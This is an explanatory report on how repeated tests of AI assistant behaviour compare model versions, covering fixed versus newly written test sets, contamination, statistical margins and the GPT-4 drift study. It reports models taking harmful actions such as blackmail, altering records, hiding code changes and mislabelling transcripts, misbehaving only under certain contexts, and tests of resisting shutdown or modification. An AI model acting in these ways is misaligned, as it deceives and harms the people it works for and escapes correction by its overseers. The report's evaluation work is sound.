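# Fixed benchmarks and newly generated situations in repeated tests of AI assistant behaviour

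## What a repeated test of an assistant compares

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Companies replace the models inside these products several times a year, and each replacement can change how the assistant treats people, including how readily it flatters them, which requests it refuses and whether it corrects a mistake. The basic way to track these changes is to put test questions to each new version and compare the results with those of the previous version.

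Suppose a test measures how often an assistant agrees with users' false claims, such as the claim that humans use only ten percent of their brains. In spring the assistant agrees with 30 out of 100 false claims, and in autumn with 20. The model may have improved, but the autumn claims may also have been easier to reject, or the company may have trained the model on the claims in the test. A few terms help distinguish these explanations.

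| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The product a person talks to | ChatGPT, as a user meets it in the app |
| Model | The trained network that produces the replies | GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Interface | Everything between the user and the model: app or API (access for programmers), system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), tools, memory, routing and settings | A memory feature that tells the model what the user believes |
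| Round | One occasion on which testers run the assistant versions under study | The spring test |
| Situation | One test case: a question, a conversation or a simulated task | The user's claim about brains |
| Fixed set | Situations that stay word for word the same in every round | The same 100 false claims in spring and autumn |
| Fresh set | Situations that people or programs write for one round, after the training of the tested models | 100 new false claims for autumn |
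| Harness | The software that presents situations, runs the conversation and collects the replies | A script that sends each claim and saves the answer |
| Judge | The person or model that scores the replies | A second model that marks each reply "agrees" or "corrects" |
| Contamination | A change in a test result because the test, or something close to it, influenced the model's training | The assistant now corrects those 100 claims and no others |

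### Behaviour and ability

Most tests of AI systems measure ability, such as whether a model can solve an equation. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. In this report, "behaviour" means propensity. For example, an assistant may answer correctly when asked how much of the brain humans use, but still agree with a user who has just said ten percent.

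Abilities and tendencies also differ in what counts as a good score. More ability is never worse for the task at hand, whereas *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models a tendency as something a system can have too much or too little of. Agreement fits that description well, since an assistant that agrees with everything is flattering its users, and one that agrees with nothing is useless when the user is right.

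### Five sources of a changed score

The difference between two rounds can be written as a sum:

observed change = change in the model + change in the interface + change in the test + contamination + chance

The 10-point fall in the example might consist of 2 points from the model, none from the interface, 3 from the test, 4 from contamination and 1 from chance. The whole fall might equally come from the model. One observed number cannot determine five unknowns, so a tester has to arrange the rounds so that some terms are zero, or measure them separately.

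Testers usually want to detect changes in the model itself. For example, new training might make an assistant more willing to correct people, even on false claims that no tester has thought of. Such changes can also be side effects of training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models further on subtly harmful medical advice, and both moved towards self-interested choices and complying with harmful requests.

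Changing the interface can change the score even if the model stays the same. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that a stored profile of the user was associated with 45 percent more agreement in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent more in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent more in GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change in GPT 5.1. A company that turns on memory between two tests could therefore make its assistant more agreeable without any new training. The content of the memory also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of memory systems, reports that with one such system, Zep, the rate at which models went along with misconceptions on moral questions fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent when the assistant had pushed back in the remembered conversation.

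Settings can also hide a change. One of Kaplan's models can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training material was harmful, but with reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The terms of the sum therefore interact, so their effects can't simply be added. The model's name may not identify the version tested either, because some names are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version.

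Here "the test" means the situations, the harness and the judge. A stricter judge lowers the agreement rate even when the replies are identical. Changing only the wording of the situations can affect the results as much as changing the model. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models and varied only how the user expressed an opinion. When the user presented a wrong answer as shared ("we think the answer is X"), accuracy fell to 0.28, which was 0.29 lower than when the user gave no opinion. The next strongest wording, an appeal to an unnamed expert, lowered accuracy by 0.16. If the writers of the autumn claims happened to use "we" more often than the writers of the spring claims, the assistant would seem to have become more sycophantic. The order of the questions can also affect the results. *Robustness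 of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes chatbots that rated the same items day after day. Their ratings differed more between days, when the order changed, than between two runs on the same day with identical prompts, probably because of the order.

In the example, contamination would mean that the company had trained the assistant on the spring claims or close copies. The assistant would then correct the user about brains because it had been trained on that test item, but would still agree with false claims about tides or vitamins. The clearest illustrations come from tests of ability. In an October 2023 talk, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) cited a coding benchmark on which GPT-4 scored perfectly on problems from before 5 September 2021 and zero on later ones.

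Last comes chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged assistant can agree with a claim in one run and correct it in the next. With 100 independent claims in each round and rates of 30 and 20 percent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 points. The 95 percent margin is then some 12 points either way, so chance alone could account for the fall of 10. With 1,000 claims per round the standard error would shrink to about 2 points. Kaplan compares the problem with that of a laboratory scale, which technicians check by weighing the same object twice. The counterpart for assistants is a null test: the tester draws two samples from the same unchanged model and sees how far apart they fall. In Kaplan's experiments most of the noise came from the model's own variability and less from the judge, so more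 questions bought more precision than a better judge would have.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, March against June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) brought repeated testing of assistants to public attention. The study compared two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API as dated snapshots, one from March and one from June. The researchers sent the same questions to both snapshots, left the system prompt at its default and set the models' randomness low.

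The first version of the paper had four tasks: recognising prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. The current version has eight. One of the new tasks is to count the "happy" numbers in an interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 becomes 10, which becomes 1.

| Task, and what the figure counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
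|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers: correct count | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions: direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion survey: gives an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% | nearly all | nearly all |
| Code: runs as delivered and passes | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Questions needing several look-ups: exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | – | almost 9 points lower |
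| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% | – | 0.8 points lower |

On the visual puzzles, both models gained about 2 points. The survey shows the clearest change in conduct. In June, GPT-4 mostly declined to give opinions that it had given in March. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27 percent of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues also asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same questions twice, which amounts to a null test. The March version's answers differed on 2.8 percent of the questions and the June version's on 7.0 percent, both well below 27 percent.

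News coverage focused on the prime number test, but with different figures from those in the table. The first version used 500 numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. In *Over just a few months*, written for Fortune, Confino (2023) rounded this to a fall from 98 percent to 2 percent on a simple math problem. Many readers concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

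### A habit that looked like a lost ability

Within weeks, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes and with no factor below 30, so that the last digit would not give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, whether it was or not, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. On their reading, all four versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in which answer they guessed. Because the original test included only primes, a change in the default answer looked like a collapse in mathematical skill.

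The current version of Chen and colleagues' paper tests 500 composite numbers alongside the 500 primes, and GPT-4's accuracy falls by 33 points, compared with 95 in the first version. According to the published figures, in June GPT-4 correctly labelled 49.9 percent of the 1,000 numbers as composite and wrongly labelled another 48.8 percent as composite. It therefore identified 12 of the 500 primes, or 2.4 percent, the same as in the first version. The added composites raised its overall score to 51.1 percent.

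If GPT-4 again recognised 97.6 percent of the primes, its March score of 84.0 percent overall means that it got about 70 percent of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, had found that it failed on almost all of theirs. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of these end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 percent on such a test. This does not prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but even the repaired test could not show whether it did.

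The objection does not account for all of the study's results. On the happy-number questions, an instruction to think step by step raised the March version of GPT-4's accuracy from 27.0 to 83.6 percent, which a fixed guess is unlikely to explain. Given the same instruction, the June version skipped the steps and usually answered that there was one happy number. These results do not show whether the June version had lost the ability or would have shown it with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that this distinction is little comfort to a user whose prompts have stopped working.

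On the code task, GPT-4's score fell from 52 to 10 percent because its June answers included formatting marks that stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the text that was not code, the June score was 70 percent. Both June scores came from the same problems and replies, so whether GPT-4 had become much worse or clearly better depended on whether the test was meant to measure its obedience to the instruction to deliver only code or its ability to program.

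Tests of conduct can go wrong in the same way as the prime test. If an assistant agrees with 30 of 100 false claims in one test and 20 in the next, it may have become better at correcting errors, or it may contradict users more often whether or not they are right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports an experiment that altered the internal activity of one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to make it less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). On topics where the model had agreed with whatever the user said, agreement fell by 89 percent. But its willingness to affirm true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by an average of 14 percent. A test using only false factual claims would not have revealed this, because the model hardly ever agreed with them even before the change.

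A sycophancy test that includes true claims as well as false ones still leaves open why a model gives way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that models give way to any new information in a prompt, whoever supplies it. In that case, part of what testers score as sycophancy has little to do with the user. The paper's experiments vary the source of the false claim and who will see the answer. A fixed set containing only users' claims would produce comparable scores from round to round, but those scores wouldn't distinguish deference to the user from general suggestibility.

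Testers disagree about whether to change the test between rounds. Some keep it fixed, arguing that only identical situations rule out the test as the cause of a changed score. Others write new situations for each round because they think old ones end up in training, and that only situations written afterwards show how the assistant treats a user it has not been prepared for. A third group would link old and new tests statistically, through situations or models common to both, so that the situations can change while the scores stay on one scale.

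## The case for keeping the test fixed

Testers who ask the same questions in every round can cite a precedent from educational testing. Since 1969 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren to find out what they know and how they compare with children tested earlier. In 1986 the people running it did not believe the results of its reading test.

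### The reading scores of 1986

NAEP's 1985-86 reading scores for 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds had fallen steeply since 1984, while those for 13-year-olds had risen slightly. NAEP's statisticians looked for a mistake and ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). They could not rule out NAEP's changes to the assessment as a cause, and their data did not allow them to estimate the effect of those changes.

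The Education Department also appointed a panel of 15 experts. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, most of the panel blamed the declines on changes in the test. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and the panel thought the changes might have hurt the weaker ones. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading specialist on the panel, thought the declines were real and pointed to a shift away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change that fast.

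The 1984 and 1986 scores could not settle this argument, because the test and the teaching had both changed between those years. NAEP used its 1988 assessment to collect new data and check whether the 1986 results were genuine. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the outcome. It found only a slight decline from 1984 to 1986, at all three ages, and a return to the 1984 level in 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The steep drops had probably appeared because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The researchers conceded that they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP again declined to publish the 1986 scores. The researchers advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." People usually credit this rule to Albert Beaton.

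The 1984 questions had stayed in the test but their surroundings had changed, which should worry anyone who tests assistants. Chatbots' ratings of identical items can also shift with the order of the questions. So Beaton's rule requires keeping the order, the instructions and the harness the same, along with the wording. NAEP's *Context Effects*, a page of the programme's technical documentation, adds that the problem is worst when the change being measured is small, because new surroundings and new time pressure can cause errors large enough to obscure it. That matters for assistants because most changes between two versions are probably small.

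Schools change what they teach, so NAEP could not keep its only test fixed indefinitely and began running two. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) dates the split in reading to a new contractor's redesign of the assessment in 1984, two years before the anomaly. A smaller "long-term trend" test kept the old procedures, including tape recordings that took pupils through the questions at a set pace. The larger "main" test could change with the curriculum, and by about 1990 it had changed so much that it needed new scales. The long-term test therefore gives comparable reading results from 1971 to 2012, whereas the main test's reading trend starts in 1992. Where the two cover the same years, their trends differ slightly, as one would expect of tests with different content.

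A fixed test can also become too outdated to keep using. NAEP's governing board dropped science from the long-term test after 1999 because the questions were seriously out of date and it was unclear how anyone could write comparable replacements.

### Why the same questions give a sharper comparison

Even if a tester could write new questions exactly as hard as the old ones on average, there would be a statistical reason to reuse the old ones. Some false claims tempt almost any assistant and others tempt none. If the tester draws new claims for each round, one round may happen to get more of the tempting ones. If both versions face the same claims, the luck of the draw affects both and largely cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the method for language models. It rests on a standard formula:

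Var(difference) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Var(A) and Var(B) measure how much each version's average score would vary if the tester repeated the test with newly drawn questions. Cov(A, B), the covariance, measures how much the two scores would rise and fall together. It is zero when each version gets separate questions, and positive when they share questions and tend to do badly on the same ones.

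In the earlier example the assistant agreed with 30 of 100 false claims in spring and 20 in autumn. Suppose now that the claims were the same both times, and that the answers lined up like this:

| | Autumn: agrees | Autumn: corrects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring: agrees | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Spring: corrects | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

For a single claim, the variance is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 in spring and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 in autumn. The covariance is the share of claims with which both versions agreed, minus the share one would expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated: 0.15 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.09. With 100 claims,

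Var(difference) = (0.21 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.0019

The standard error is the square root of this, about 4.4 points, so the 95 percent margin is 8.5 points either way. With separate claims the margin was 12 points, so chance could explain the fall of 10 points. Sharing the claims narrows the margin enough to rule out chance at the 95 percent standard. A tester using new claims in each round would need about 195 per round to reach the same precision.

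When the two scores vary equally, using the same questions reduces the variance of their difference by a proportion equal to their correlation. Miller's worked example assumes a correlation of 0.5, which should halve the variance, but he finds a reduction of only a third because he calculates 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 as 1/9 instead of 1/12. He then uses 1/9 to estimate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. The correct figure on his assumptions is about 727, so the error understates the case for shared questions. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, and the scores of two versions of one assistant are probably more strongly correlated.

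Pairing removes only the variation from the choice of questions, and the model's answers to the same question can still vary. Asking each version every question several times and averaging the scores reduces this remaining variation. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

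Miller advises against removing the randomness by turning down the temperature, the setting that controls it. An assistant that agrees with a claim six times in ten would then agree every time, and one that agrees four times in ten would never agree. The test would become coarser, and it would describe the assistant at a setting its users may not have.

Related questions don't count as separate evidence. Miller recalculated the margins of error for a reading test with several questions on each passage and found them three times as wide as the simple formula gives. None of these methods is new. *evalci* (2026), a software library that does such calculations for language models, contains only routines that are decades old, as its developers point out.

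### Two fixed sets in use

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety score measured on one version of a model still holds for the next. They used three successive generations from each of four lines of freely downloadable models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). None of the twelve models had more than 12 billion parameters. Every model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks in three prompt formats, for a total of 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers.

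Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one generation to the next. When Fan and colleagues simulated models whose true scores never changed, chance alone produced an average movement of 2.2 points. The observed average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when they left out any one benchmark or any one line. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. They advise attaching a safety score to the exact version tested and measuring again at every substantial release.

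The average depends heavily on a few large changes. Four of the 40 make up a third of the total, and three of those four are from Qwen, whose score on a test of social stereotypes went from 40.7 percent to 65.0 and back to 43.0. The median change is 5.7 points, still well above what chance would give. The finding on truthfulness is much weaker. Fan and colleagues report an average fall of 3.1 points per generation, but the score fell by 26.6 points between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and the other seven steps average a slight gain.

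It is also unclear how much of this is conduct. Of the five benchmarks, only TruthfulQA appears in close to its standard form. For CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, the models had to choose between two sentences, whereas the original compares how probable a model finds each one. The two safety benchmarks, ToxiGen and XSTest, became two-way choices, and the researchers derived the right answers by rule from the datasets' labels. XSTest was designed to test whether models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, but a model that answers a yes-or-no question about such a request neither fulfils nor refuses it.

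For these reasons, the scores are not comparable with published results for the same benchmarks. The comparison within the study is more reliable, because all twelve models were tested on the same unusual variants. This is a strength of a fixed set, since even an imperfect measure can still reveal a change if it is imperfect in the same way each time. But Fan and colleagues kept only the totals for each evaluation, not the answers to individual questions, so they could not use the other strength, pairing, and had to compare the totals as if each model had received its own sample. They have since changed their software to save every answer. They also did not check for contamination, the main worry about any set that stays in use.

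Kaplan tested fewer models but checked the quality of the test more carefully. Thirty questions on self-interest tested whether a model would turn down resources or freedoms that its task did not require, and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six paraphrases, so that the result would not depend on one choice of words. Because paraphrases of the same question are not independent, Kaplan calculated the margins of error by resampling whole questions. A third set had 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without paraphrases.

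In the null tests, each of 40 configurations (a model with a particular training and particular settings) answered everything twice. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Kaplan also calculated the smallest shift that each comparison would detect four times out of five. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning switched on. With reasoning off, and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, the answers varied more and the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points. On the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. To detect a 5-point shift in the noisier models, Kaplan would have needed 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

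To calibrate the test, Kaplan then trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical answers, a chosen share of them subtly harmful, and checked whether the measured shift grew with that share. The table shows the change in Qwen's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
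|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

Kaplan found no change at the 75 percent dose with reasoning on, and the data put any shift within 3 points in either direction. Readers can decide whether that is small enough. Many reports of "no change" give no such bound and might conceal a large shift. Kaplan's bound holds only with reasoning on. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) before the answer were enough to hide most of the shift, reducing it from 21 points to 5.

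Supporters of fixed tests can cite this result. Both rows of the table used the same trained model and the same questions, so the gap between them must come from the reasoning setting. If Kaplan had written new questions for the second row, they might have caused some of the gap. The result is also a warning, because a tester who kept reasoning on in every run would have missed the change.

Scores for the same unaltered model varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, as much as the smallest shift the test could detect, so it is safer to run both versions on one server. In a trial run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score fell by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points while self-interest fell by about 18, so the overall average alone would have missed the change. Kaplan induced all these shifts on purpose, in two small models, and nobody yet knows whether a company's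 own updates can be measured as precisely.

### When almost every answer is right

With reasoning turned on, Qwen gave acceptable answers to about 95 percent of the questions on self-interest, so its score had little room to rise but plenty to fall. Many fixed tests reach this point, which researchers call saturation, because models improve while the questions stay the same.

OpenAI has dealt with saturation by adding harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, explains that the company's older Standard evaluations had become relatively saturated. OpenAI therefore introduced Production Benchmarks, sets of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. It has also retired two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models pass them.

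People who favour fixed tests can accept new ones as long as the old test is kept, since it can still show when a model gets worse. Suppose a model gives the right response to 99 percent of 1,000 questions and its successor manages only 95 percent. The standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, even without pairing the answers by question, so the 4-point fall would be easy to detect. When scores are high, progress can also be easier to see in the failure rate. On one of OpenAI's newer prompt-injection tests, the success rate rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent, so the failure rate fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent, about one eighteenth of what it had been.

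Harder replacements also bias comparisons in favour of newer models. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Every model has its own weak spots, so a set made from those of older models will make a newer one look better by comparison, even if it has just as many elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges this effect for a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to give help that it should refuse. Automated attackers had written them to defeat earlier GPT models, so the company expected those models to do worse. A set chosen before either model existed avoids this bias.

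OpenAI warns that results from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. Instead of continuing the old series of scores, it reports new scores for the earlier models beside those for GPT-6 Astra. This follows Beaton's rule within each report, but the resulting trend covers only the models in the table.

### Repairing a faulty test

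Fixed tests contain mistakes, and Beaton's rule, taken literally, would forbid correcting them. The usual defence, that a constant mistake affects both versions and cancels out, holds only if both versions respond to the faulty questions in the same way. Suppose that 10 of the 100 "false" claims are true. In spring the assistant agrees with 27 of the 90 false claims and 3 of the 10 true ones, a total of 30. By autumn it is better at telling true claims from false ones and agrees with 15 of the false claims and 9 of the true ones, a total of 24. The measured improvement is 6 points, but agreement with the claims that really are false has fallen by 13 points, from 30 percent to about 17. The test understates the improvement because an assistant that gets better at recognising true claims agrees with more of the mislabelled ones, and each agreement counts as an error.

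Testers should repair a faulty test, but the repaired version is a new test. It needs its own version number, and testers have to recompute earlier scores on it before comparing them with later ones. In the 2023 study of GPT-4, the model's score on the original prime-number test, which contained only primes, fell 95 points between March and June, while its score on the enlarged test fell 33. Comparing the March score on the original test (97.6 percent) with the June score on the enlarged one (51.1 percent) would instead give a fall of about 46 points.

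The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card contains two repairs of this kind. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the original run. On the same day it noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A reader who has the dates and both sets of results can tell whether a score changed because the test changed or because the model did.

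Some faults take more work to repair than others. If the answer key is wrong, the tester can score the stored replies again, and if a question makes no sense, the tester can drop it from every round. Both repairs are possible only if the tester has saved the individual replies, as Kaplan recommends. Rewording a question is harder, because the old models have to answer the new version and their provider may have withdrawn them. The tester can then at least run the old and new tests side by side on current models for one round, to see how much the results differ. NAEP did this in 2004, when it finally updated the procedures of its long-term test. It tested one sample of pupils the old way and another the new way, found that the results differed by only a few points, and reported both on the existing scale.

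## The case for new situations at every round

Beaton's rule assumes that test-takers have not practised on the questions. Nobody can assume this of an AI assistant, because its developers can read any published test and have good reason to care about the score. Testers who want new situations in every round accept that identical questions give smaller margins of error, but object that the score may not measure the intended behaviour. If a company has trained its assistant on the 100 false claims, repeating those claims in spring and autumn gives a very precise measurement, but mostly of the effect of that training.

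### How a fixed test wears out

Developers train models on text gathered from the web, which includes published tests. These tests are hard to filter out. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that people copy new benchmarks into code repositories and forums and build other datasets from them, and that a model can also learn the questions from another model's output. Even a new test may contain old questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent took at least some of their material from earlier ones.

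Developers also train on the failures that a test exposes. If the spring test shows that an assistant endorses the claim about brains, its developer will naturally write training examples in which an assistant corrects such claims. The assistant may well improve, but even if nobody copied the test, the autumn score on the same claims will exaggerate the improvement because the training targeted exactly those claims. OpenAI credits its simulated conversations about mental health with enabling continued improvements in safety, so it uses one family of tests both to guide its work and to report the results.

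A score can mislead even if no model trains on the test or anything like it. Suppose a company trains ten candidate versions of an assistant, each of which would agree with 20 percent of false claims in general. It releases the one that agrees least often on a fixed set of 100 claims. Each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the scores were independent, the lowest of the ten would be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 6 points, below the true value. But the scores are correlated because all ten candidates face the same claims, and with a correlation of 0.5 the average gap shrinks to 4.4 points. The released assistant would then agree with about 16 percent of the false claims in the test, but 20 percent of new ones. Companies make many such choices, between datasets, training methods and settings, and the spurious gains can add up.

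### Old and new problems in tests of ability

Researchers first measured these effects on tests of ability, where wrong answers are easy to recognise. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems meant to mirror GSM8k, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text, which suggests that leaked text was one cause. But the most capable models of the time showed little or no gap, and even the worst-affected families could solve many problems they had not seen.

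Other testers relied on publication dates. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contests and records when each one appeared, so that a tester can score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as maths competitions and news articles. Both projects apply the same reasoning as Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 example of dated coding problems. Outsiders can check a publication date more easily than a company's assurance that it filtered its training data. But the questions stop being new once the next generation of models trains on them, so testers have to keep collecting more.

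Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider this costly and unsustainable, and in *LASTINGBENCH* they propose rewriting old questions instead. As part of their case, they gave nine models reading-comprehension questions in the original wording and in a paraphrase. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for five of the models on one dataset, 2WikiMQA.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase |
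|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

A tester comparing the two 32B models, which belong to successive generations, would report a gain of 22 points with the original wording but a loss of 7 with the paraphrases. Fang and colleagues attribute the falls in score to memorisation, which is plausible for the Qwen3 models. But memorisation cannot explain why four of the nine models did better on the paraphrases, in one case by 17 points. Rewording evidently also changes how difficult the questions are, by different amounts for different models.

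### When the newer questions may be harder

The GPT-6 Astra system card reports a much larger gap. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, scores 81.7 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of skill at exploiting known software flaws. It scores 5.5 percent on a similar set that OpenAI built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

OpenAI suspects that contamination has inflated scores on the older test, and it has some direct evidence. In one of the older cases, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. But ExploitBench gives partial credit for intermediate steps, whereas the figure for the newer set is a success rate. The newer cases may also be harder. Astra scores 100 percent on the older test and 31.5 percent on the newer set, and the small GPT-6 Luna scores 43.4 percent and zero. Contamination, harder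 cases and stricter scoring would each make all three models score lower on the newer set, and the published figures are not enough to separate their effects.

To separate contamination from a difference in difficulty, a tester needs a model that cannot have learned from either set. If that model also does worse on the new questions, they are probably harder. The tester can then estimate how much of the gap is due to contamination by comparing its scores on both sets with those of the model under study. The strongest models in the GSM1k study served roughly this purpose. They did about equally well on both sets, so the new problems were probably not much harder, although a small increase in difficulty would hardly affect a model that solves nearly everything. Bean and colleagues advise anyone who revises a benchmark to report results on the old and new versions together, which at least makes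 the gap visible.

### Good conduct that stops at the test

Many tests of conduct have no answer key for a model to memorise, as a maths test does. An assistant can correct a user in many acceptable ways, for example. A test of conduct is contaminated when a model has learned, even without memorising any response, to behave well in the tested situations or ones much like them, but this good behaviour does not carry over to others.

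Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has produced this effect on purpose. Its "agentic misalignment" tests are simulated scenarios in which leading models had taken harmful actions such as blackmail. Its researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those scenarios. The model then misbehaved less often on those tests, but it did no better on a separate automated audit that the researchers had kept out of its training. They consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much.

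Other training did carry over. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude's conduct improved after training on documents about its constitution (the company's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, although neither resembled any of the tests. A second-hand summary on the blog ice-ice-bear (2026) gives figures for a third kind of material, in which an assistant advises users facing ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice reportedly improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and improved the result of the separate audit more.

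This supports the case for fixed tests more than one might expect. If a company's training material is very different from the test, a better score on the same scenarios is good evidence of a general change, and new scenarios aren't needed. But outsiders rarely know what a company trained on. They see only the score, which fell after both kinds of training.

Anthropic's later work gives another reason to look beyond an established test. After the company had reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, researchers explored a wider range of simulated deployments and found four other kinds of failure, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human stand-in (Anthropic). These failures show how much a set of blackmail scenarios leaves untested, though they do not prove that the earlier progress was narrow. Because the researchers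 were searching for failures, their results also do not show how common such failures are or whether they have become more common.

Even old questions can expose a problem when they are asked in a new context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on bad security advice. In some of the training data, the user explained that the bad advice was for teaching purposes, such as a workshop. One group of models trained on such conversations gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When the researchers introduced the same questions with a remark about preparing materials for a security class, 11.6 percent of the answers were misaligned. On a question about the model's wish, the figure was 29.8 percent.

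These models would have scored perfectly in every round if the tester had repeated the standard questions. New questions might have produced the same result unless some happened to resemble the training conversations. New questions protect against preparation for particular questions, but they may not include the circumstances in which a model misbehaves, so the tester also has to vary the situations deliberately.

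### How OpenAI tested whether Astra's training carried over

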